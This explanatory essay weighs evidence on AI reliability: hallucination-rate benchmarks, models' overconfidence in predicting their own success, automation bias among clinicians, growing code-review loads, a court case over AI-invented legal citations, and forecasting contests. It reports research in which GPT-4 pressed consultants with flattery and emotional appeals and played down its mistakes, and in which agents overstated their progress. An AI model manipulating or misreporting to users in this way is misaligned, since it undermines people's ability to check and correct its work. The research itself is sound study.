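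The study proves that scoring by accuracy favours guessing, but it doesn't measure how many false answers this causes. Developers can reject a good precaution because of its cost, or because users dislike models that often decline to answer. Training can also create overconfidence directly. In MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say I'm not sure*, Isha Puri says models become "more capable and more overconfident at the same time". She helped develop RLCR, a training method that rewards accurate confidence as well as right answers. When models trained with RLCR wrote several answers to a question, choosing the one with the highest stated confidence improved accuracy.

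Models differ widely in how readily they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 of them on names of microbes that do not exist, with "NA" as a permitted reply. Models classified between 0.5% and 92% of the invented microbes anyway. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, had the best result, slightly better than GPT-5's. But because every name in the test was invented, a model that always replied "NA" would score 100%. Fan and colleagues found that models decline more readily when a work is made up than when it is real but obscure, so tests with invented names probably make models look better at abstaining than they are.

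### How to read a hallucination rate

A useful test has to reward correct answers and penalise wrong ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built one in 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. The models have no search tool. They are told that abstaining is better than being wrong, and that they should answer only if confident.

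Another model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For instance, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The benchmark then reports three figures:

accuracy = correct / all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

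The net score deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. It is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so results from the two versions are not comparable. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. The remaining 10% were partly correct or not attempted, which makes its hallucination rate about 22/32, or 69%. But among the answers that were clearly right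 or wrong, only 22/90, or 24%, were wrong.

A hypothetical model that gets 60% of the questions right and 19% wrong has a hallucination rate of 19/40, or 48%, far lower than Fable's. But the share of its answers that are wrong is 19/79, or 24%, the same as Fable's, so a user would have the same reason to doubt an answer from either model. Fable's hallucination rate is higher mainly because it gets more questions right, which leaves fewer on which it could have abstained.

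Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have much lower rates, 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. Carbon also has the highest net score, 54. Its rate and net score together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and just under 5% incorrectly.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
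| Imagined model | 60% | 19% | 21% | 48% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

The calculated figures could be off by about a point because they come from rounded scores. Carbon gave roughly nine fewer correct answers than Fable per 100 questions, and about 17 fewer incorrect ones. Argon gave even fewer of both. Its net score isn't among the three highest, so it can't be above 46, and with a rate of 4%, its accuracy can't be above about 48%. Argon almost never gave an incorrect answer, but it didn't give a fully correct one on at least half of the questions.

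Some of that difference may come from differences in the models' knowledge. The published figures don't show how many questions Carbon or Argon would have answered correctly if they had attempted them.

Which model is better depends on the cost of a mistake. The table below applies other penalties to the same answers.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
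| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable scores higher than Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. That could be true for someone collecting ideas who will check every one. Carbon is better for a user who will rely on the answers. Both systems might score higher at the larger penalties if the instructions stated the penalty, because they could then abstain more often.

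Results from the original version show that a model with a low hallucination rate can still answer poorly. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had 39% accuracy, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64% respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but it answered just 16% of the questions correctly and therefore about 22% incorrectly. Only three of the 36 models tested had a net score above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

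Jackson and colleagues also found that models with high general capability did not reliably have low hallucination rates, which is further evidence that a broadly capable model can be undependable. They warn against applying a model's result to other sets of questions. The hospital's model would probably have a search tool, and it would write a memo in paragraphs instead of short answers, so its error rate and how often it declines to answer might both be different.

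### Whether models can predict their own success

An AI system that can tell in advance which tasks are too difficult can decline them before wasting anyone's time. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this ability on programming tasks, because running tests can show whether a program works. They first asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except in the Claude family.

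In the next experiment, the models received nine job offers one after another, in 512 different sequences. A successful job earned $1 and a failed one cost $1, so accepting a job made money on average only if the chance of success was above 50%. The researchers chose the jobs so that a model could do half of them. A model that accepted every job would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the jobs it could do would average 50 cents per offer. After each job, the model was told whether it had succeeded.

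By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had become more selective, accepting about half of the jobs, and its profits rose. It turned down the jobs in which it had the least confidence, but it had become no better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. The models' decisions were broadly sensible given their own estimates of their chances of success, so most of the losses came from estimates that were too high. No model fully corrected its overconfidence, even after repeated failures.

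The last experiment used 499 longer tasks in which an agent had to repair a fault in a real software project. After every use of a tool, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. For most of the ten models, the estimates did not improve as the agent learned more about the fault. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that generated intermediate reasoning did no better than the others, and some did worse.

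An agent's report that the work is going well is therefore weak evidence that it is, particularly late in a long task. The result has some limits. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current ones may do better. In the first two experiments, the researchers also turned off intermediate reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before estimating its chances. If some software tests wrongly rejected good repairs, the agents would look more overconfident than they were, as happened with the faulty tasks in τ-bench.

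People are often overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia and drawing-interpretation questions in which models were usually at least as good as people at telling which questions they would get right. But Barkan and colleagues had no comparable results from human programmers, so their own experiments can't show whether a software engineer would have predicted the repairs more accurately.

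### When nobody can mark the answer

Every formula in this section can be used only if we know which answers were right. Nobody has that information for the hospital's decision when the memo arrives, and some of it may never exist. If the board buys the test, it will learn how many patients received false alarms, but not what would have happened to them without the test. If it declines, it will learn even less. Two boards could also see the same results and disagree about whether buying the test was a good decision.

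The memo's 95% could refer to the chance that the cited figures are correct, that most specialists would agree with the recommendation, or that the board will be satisfied with it in two years. A model could be well calibrated on one of these and badly miscalibrated on another.

The 95% may also depend on an assumption that isn't stated in the memo. Suppose the recommendation has a 95% chance of being right if the prevalence is above 5%, and is wrong otherwise. If there is a 60% chance that the prevalence is that high, the recommendation has a 57% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover errors that depend on something outside the request. Their analysis also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, whereas a memo can be slightly or disastrously wrong.

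The 38 tasks used by Bhattacharyya and colleagues included questions about ethics and social situations, with answers supplied by the test makers. Even with the most informative self-rating for each type of task, failures were easier to predict in some fields than in others. Confidence that is a good guide to accuracy on factual questions may therefore be less reliable in another field. Where people disagree about the answers, a test can at best measure whether a model's confidence matches how often it agrees with whoever wrote the key.

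Researchers can score forecasts with the formulas above because events eventually show whether the forecasts were right. The hospital can likewise ask for predictions it can check later. The memo could replace a confidence level for the whole recommendation with the chance that more than half of positive results in the first year will be right, and the chance that follow-up examinations will cost less than a stated amount.

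It would take a long time to learn much from whole recommendations, even if the board agreed on how to mark them. A model that states 95% confidence in its recommendations but is right 85% of the time has an 18% chance of making at most one mistake in 20. A hospital that commissions three such memos a year would need almost seven years to collect 20 results, and would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Factual claims accumulate much faster, since a single memo can contain 60 of them. But a model could be well calibrated on all 60 and still give too little weight to the patients who receive false alarms.

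## What human review catches and what it misses

The hospital's reviewer has ten minutes for the memo. To remove an error in that time, he has to choose to check the claim that contains it, find evidence about that claim, recognise that the evidence contradicts it, and correct the memo or send it back.

### How many errors a review removes

Suppose a longer report has 200 claims, 10 of them wrong, and the reviewer has time to check 50. When he checks a wrong claim, he finds the relevant evidence 95% of the time, recognises the error in 90% of those cases, and acts on 94% of the errors he recognises. He therefore removes about 80% of the wrong claims he checks (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.94).

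If he picks the 50 claims at random, they contain 2.5 errors on average, and he removes 2. If he picks them using a confidence score that is good at separating correct claims from incorrect ones, they might contain 6 errors, and he would remove about 5. The table is based on five minutes per claim, roughly what the two students needed when they checked the judging system in HalluHard.

| Claims checked | Errors among them | Errors removed | Errors left | Time |
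|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 2.5 | 2 | 8 | 4 hours |
| 50 with the lowest confidence | 6 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4 hours |
| All 200 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 17 hours |

Reviewers can also introduce errors. If this reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the correct claims he checks, the random review adds about one error while removing two, which halves its benefit.

The calculation also leaves out omissions, because an omission isn't one of the 200 claims. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a machine-written review that seemed competent at first, and another draft that left out eleven of the papers assigned to it. Nobody could have discovered the missing papers by checking that draft sentence by sentence. A reviewer needs a separate list of what the document should contain, preferably written before they read it.

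Good writing used to help reviewers decide where to look. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that reviewers of academic papers long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought, and thorough description as a sign of thorough method. Language models produce both with little effort, so a careless passage may look no different from a careful one. Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing, but this proposal is untested.

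### When people follow wrong advice

*Automation bias* is undue reliance on a machine's advice. It can lead people to follow bad advice (errors of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (errors of omission).

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

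| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not prevent it. Because the comparison is with right suggestions rather than unaided work, part of the gap reflects the help radiologists got when the suggestions were right. But wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

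Pathologists and other specialists changed their minds much less often in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They judged whether a measurement used in examining tissue was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, so on this measure the advice did more harm than good. The study reports the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%. Because that rate is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, specialists must have followed a higher share of the wrong advice. Time pressure did not change how often automation bias occurred but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

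Other AI advice has helped considerably. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians, mostly qualified dermatologists, answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, they saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, with links to its sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

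The physicians accepted CORA's answer in 64% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong. They kept their own answer in 65% of the cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong. They were clearly not following it blindly, but they still gave up about a third of the right answers that it contradicted. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from the physicians simply reconsidering their answers.

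It is unclear how much of this occurs in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in a working clinical setting, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The physicians evidently did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison does not show what they would have done with a wrong assessment, because the researchers did not plant any.

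### Whether people and AI do better together

A person who reviews a model's output can do better than they would unaided and still do worse than the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes these two comparisons separately in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

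The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
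| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 |

One experiment used the same design to test people and an AI on different tasks. People working alone had 55% accuracy in detecting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73% for the AI alone and 69% for the two together. In identifying birds, people alone had 81% accuracy, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

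Simple arithmetic shows why a weaker reviewer can lower the accuracy of a stronger system. If the AI is right in a share q of cases, and the reviewer repairs a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, then

accuracy after review = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)c

Review improves on the AI's accuracy only if c/s is greater than q/(1 − q), where q is the share of answers the AI gets right, c is the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that the reviewer makes wrong. If the AI is right 73% of the time, c has to be more than about 2.7 times s. If the AI is right 95% of the time, c has to be more than 19 times s, so a reviewer who makes 2% of the right answers wrong has to correct more than 38% of the wrong ones.

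In the counts published by Chanda and colleagues, CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (34%), but a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (10%). The first rate is 3.2 times the second. It would have had to be more than 7 times the second for the physicians to improve on CORA's accuracy, because CORA was right 7 times as often as it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 82.6%, well above what they achieved alone but about five points below CORA's.

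These figures don't imply that hospitals should remove the physicians. The questions had fixed answers and supplied all the facts, whereas a physician with a real patient also has to gather them. Results varied widely across the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues examined, nearly all of which predate today's language models. In over 95% of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between people and the AI in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

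Later trials with physicians mostly agree with the meta-analysis. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant benefit from giving physicians access to GPT-4, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but again the results neither showed nor ruled out an advantage for physicians with AI over the AI alone.

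The hospital's memo is partly a creation task and partly a decision. A manager may improve the text considerably by adding local facts and cutting irrelevant passages, yet be no better than the model at judging the medical evidence, so the manager's editing and judgement need to be tested separately.

### When a reviewer questions the model

A reviewer who suspects an error may ask the model about it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did this with GPT-4. Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues at Harvard and Warwick ran the study, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. They asked the consultants to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment, and logged all 4,339 prompts.

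When a consultant challenged its recommendation, GPT-4 often defended it. It first added supporting statistics and other information. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4's replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. It answered further questions with a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its reasoning and its rapport with the consultant. When GPT-4 admitted a mistake, it sometimes called it minor.

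Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244. The two figures are compatible if 244 took part and 72 of them tried to validate the answers. Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. BCG's account of its 2023 experiment describes a business problem-solving task that had a "right" answer and that the researchers expected GPT-4 to get wrong. But the model's age is a good reason not to assume that current models behave the same way.

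The finding also seems to conflict with the evidence on sycophancy, since chat models have often abandoned correct answers when users asked "Are you sure?" The difference may lie in the form of the challenge: a model can agree with a user who proposes another answer, whereas a consultant who asks for a justification is requesting arguments for the existing one. Nobody has tested this explanation on the BCG conversations. Either way, the model's reply is a poor test of its first answer, because the model may defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

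Walsh reports suggested defences: checking facts outside the chat, requesting neutral language, and having other models criticise the output. Checking facts outside the chat is the most direct, since a trial report does not change with the reviewer's tone.

### What happens to review when output grows

A reviewer who could check each document properly may stop doing so when twice as many arrive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April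 2026.

By April 2026, the company had roughly reached the target. Total pull requests were 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
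| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The amount of careful review did not fall. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in a later period of the same length. The number that received a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to 65, but the number without any human review rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

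It is harder to tell whether quality suffered. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues. But the reversal rate doesn't count defects that nobody has noticed yet, or code that works but will be difficult to maintain. Reviewers who approved a change without comment may also have read it carefully, and some human reviews may have been unnecessary.

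After adjusting for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other changes by the same author in the same month. The company's choice of which changes to label as AI-written could have affected this comparison, which covers one company with generous AI budgets and engineers who were used to the tools. Many organisations would have no reversal rate to monitor. For example, if a hospital department tripled its output of memos, it would have no test suite to catch a bad recommendation in one of them.

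### Three rounds of AI review in Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

A lawsuit in New York shows what can happen when people skip their part of a review. In June 2025, the lawyer Steven Feldman filed a brief asking a federal court to dismiss trademark and other claims against his client, Affable Avenue. Two days later, Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, sent him a list of false citations. At least thirteen of the cited cases did not exist, and eight real cases did not contain the quotations the brief attributed to them.

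At a hearing in August, Feldman said that 14 of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist. He testified that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He had run some of its arguments through vLex, a legal research service, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally had an AI program check it again. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

He also suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Judge Katherine Polk Failla, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), did not find this credible and concluded that he had used AI to generate the citations and never properly verified them. She added that he would have broken the rules even if his account were true, because lawyers must read the cases they cite. We therefore have only his account of the three rounds, and can't use the case to judge how well those programs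 detect invented citations.

Checking the brief would not have required unusual skill. Feldman said he could use the major legal databases at a bar association's library but hadn't had time to go. MacMull found the errors within two days, and as an outsider he had no reason to believe the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check the next draft too, but MacMull refused.

Feldman then made similar mistakes under the court's scrutiny. His written explanation attributed a quotation to a real decision that does not contain it. The court found the words in an online article about that decision. A later brief cited a nonexistent case in place of a real one he had cited correctly before. By then he knew which claims to check and where to find the evidence, but he did not act on that knowledge.

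On 5 February 2026, Failla entered default judgment against Feldman's client, Affable, which lost without a decision on the merits of its defence. She found that Feldman had acted in bad faith, and based the penalty on his repeated conduct and evasive answers as well as the false citations. She did not object to the use of AI itself. The case is a poor guide to the usual penalty for one careless brief, but it shows that a client may suffer when a lawyer's review fails. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) remarks that the client's remaining remedy is presumably to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

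Charlotin's database contains many other filings with false citations. Someone working for another party caught the ones in this filing. A purchasing memo is unlikely to get that kind of check, because it rarely has an opponent with a reason to look for errors.

### Tested remedies and their costs

One way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites experimental evidence that this makes people less likely to rely too much on AI advice. However, the physicians in the CORA study answered first and still abandoned a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. This method also takes the most time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. A hospital might reserve it for the recommendation itself, and ask the reviewer to write down the minimum acceptable specificity and the prevalence he expects before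 opening the memo.

Linked evidence takes less effort to check, but it can mislead. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: accepted the correction | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
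| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were more willing to accept CORA's advice, good or bad, when a source seemed to support it. This helped on average, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most raters judged that a source supported its answer and 66% of the time otherwise. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up the right one in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. Physicians may also have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

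Explanations have had mixed effects. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between systems with and without explanations, or between those with and without displayed confidence. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce undue reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. In a study cited by *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy even when it came with visual explanations.

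*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats in a randomised experiment. Each of 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, and some of them received advice from GPT-4. The last column shows how often the radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4. Where it has two values, the first is for cases in which GPT-4's explanation was right but its diagnosis was wrong.

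| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25%, 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 63%, 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically clear. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors. However, radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis, and GPT-4 was also right more often in this format. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. It still had an advantage in an analysis of all the cases that controlled for GPT-4's correctness. The result for the list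 of five diagnoses is more surprising, since listing alternatives is standard medical practice and might be expected to encourage doubt.

Targeted checks take little extra time, but they depend on how well the claims are selected. The reviewer should check a claim that could reverse the recommendation before a less certain one that hardly matters.

A second reviewer roughly doubles the cost of review. The benefit depends on whether the two reviewers check the same claims or different ones. The table shows the errors removed from the 200-claim report, assuming each reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the claims they check and the reviewers' misses are unrelated.

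| First 50 claims chosen | One reviewer | Second reviewer checks the same 50 | Second reviewer checks 50 others at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| With a good confidence signal | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

If claims are selected for review at random, a second reviewer is far more useful checking different claims than rechecking the same ones. If the selection uses a good signal of which claims are likely to be wrong, the two options are almost equal, and rechecking is worthwhile when errors in those claims would do the most damage. Rechecking helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, or if the second sees the first's verdict and defers to it.

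AI reviewers tend to make the same criticisms as one another more often than human reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals with the help of 45 scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, so one AI reviewer can add a useful perspective to a human panel, though someone has to deal with the points that are wrong. A second or third AI reviewer adds less because more of its criticisms repeat those of the first.

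### When review takes longer than the work

Using a model saves time only if the request and the review take less time than the model saves. Let W be the time a person would need to do the work unaided, P the time to write the request, V the time to review the result, and r the chance that the result is so poor that the person has to start again. On average, the model saves time if

P + V + rW < W

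An analyst might need 16 hours to write the hospital's memo alone. If the request takes an hour, checking all 60 claims takes five, and there is a 25% chance of having to start again, the average is 10 hours. With a 70% chance of starting again, the average is about 17 hours, and the analyst would do better to write the memo alone from the beginning. The model can easily produce a longer memo with 200 claims, but checking them all would take about 17 hours even if every one proved right, so the analyst would again do better to work alone.

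In practice, people can be slower with AI. In one field study, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, although that figure covers the whole task and not just the review. In controlled experiments, AI made developers 21 to 56% faster on isolated tasks. The physicians who managed patients better with GPT-4 also took longer, though a hospital might consider the improvement worth the time.

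Review is quick when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm, as with a program that has good tests or a case that a lawyer can look up. It is slow when the reviewer has to repeat the search that produced the answer. For example, to check whether a memo has weighed all the important clinical trials, a reviewer has to search for them again. An analyst who wrote the memo herself would already know which trials she had read and why she had rejected some, while a reviewer has to reconstruct this from the text. Her memo could also contain mistakes, so a fair comparison would include the time to review it.

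The hospital's reviewer can't check 60 claims in ten minutes, but he can start with quicker checks. Searching the memo for "specificity" would reveal the two conflicting figures in less than a minute, and a search for the cited trial would find nothing. If he had written down beforehand what the board needs to know, he would also notice that the memo gives no prevalence. Any of these faults would justify sending the memo back, if the hospital lets him delay the purchase. If his only options are to approve the memo or repair it before the board meets, he will probably correct the specificity, delete the trial and let the recommendation stand.

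## Results on whole judgements in forecasting, medicine and research

A memo could be free of all these faults and still recommend the wrong purchase. To find out whether a model reaches sound conclusions, researchers have to test it on complete judgements. They also need to know how well competent people do on the same cases, because experts often disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier judgements.

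### How much human experts disagree

Kahneman's split of error into bias and noise, which he developed with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is exact for numerical estimates:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose that follow-up examinations will cost the hospital £100,000 a year. In one office, four analysts all estimate £110,000, so the bias is £10,000 and the noise is zero. In another, two analysts estimate £90,000 and two estimate £110,000, so the bias is zero and the noise is £10,000. The two offices have the same mean squared error, but averaging the second office's estimates gives exactly the right figure, while averaging the first office's estimates changes nothing.

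This matters when an organisation replaces many advisers with one model. If a group of ten hospitals replaces its ten analysts with the same model, it will remove the differences between the analysts' judgements, but any bias in the model will affect every hospital.

In a noise audit, professionals independently judge the same prepared cases. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes one at an insurance company, where the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between adjusters settling identical claims. Quotes of £7,250 and £12,750, for example, differ by 55% of their average. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%.

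Some noise arises because certain people are always stricter than their colleagues, or react in their own way to a particular kind of case. The rest arises because the same person can judge the same case differently on different occasions. Kahneman and his co-authors cite a study of 682 college admissions decisions in which officers gave more weight to academic strengths on cloudy days. A model that changes its recommendation when the same request is repeated has a similar problem.

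Scientists also often disagree when they judge the same work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions to accept or reject. At that rate, if each committee accepted 25 papers out of 100, each would reject about half of the papers that the other accepted.

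A model that disagrees with one expert may therefore be no worse than a second expert. A fair test compares the model's judgements with those of several experts or, better, with what happened.

### Forecasting

Forecasters give probabilities for future events, and researchers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known, often with the Brier score. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an exceptionally accurate record.

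A forecasting test is valid only if the model doesn't already know the outcome. Some researchers use past events and try to hide everything published afterwards, but this often fails because the model's training text may include the outcome, or a search engine may return a later article with the wrong date. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a model that narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). The model was ahead only after the researchers adjusted its probabilities to correct its calibration, and they did not adjust the crowd's. The result did not hold in an informal check on other questions.

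*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that avoids leaked answers by using only questions that are still open when forecasts are made. It combines dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics, with market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events.

Superforecasters were clearly ahead at first, with a Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025 compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5. A forecaster would get those scores by always giving the actual outcome a probability of about 72% and about 68%, respectively.

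By July 2026, that gap had largely closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, which runs the benchmark, could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several models to search for information, make forecasts and combine them. It was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of superforecasters in preliminary results.

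The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, so if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time. The p-values for xAI's and Google DeepMind's systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results do not prove equal accuracy, since a real difference could be too small for the test to detect.

The human forecasts in the comparison are also old, since the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It extends their results to newer questions with a statistical method that it admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and update often. The company has an interest in the outcome,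 but its criticism of the baseline is sound. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

### Whether the systems add anything to the market price

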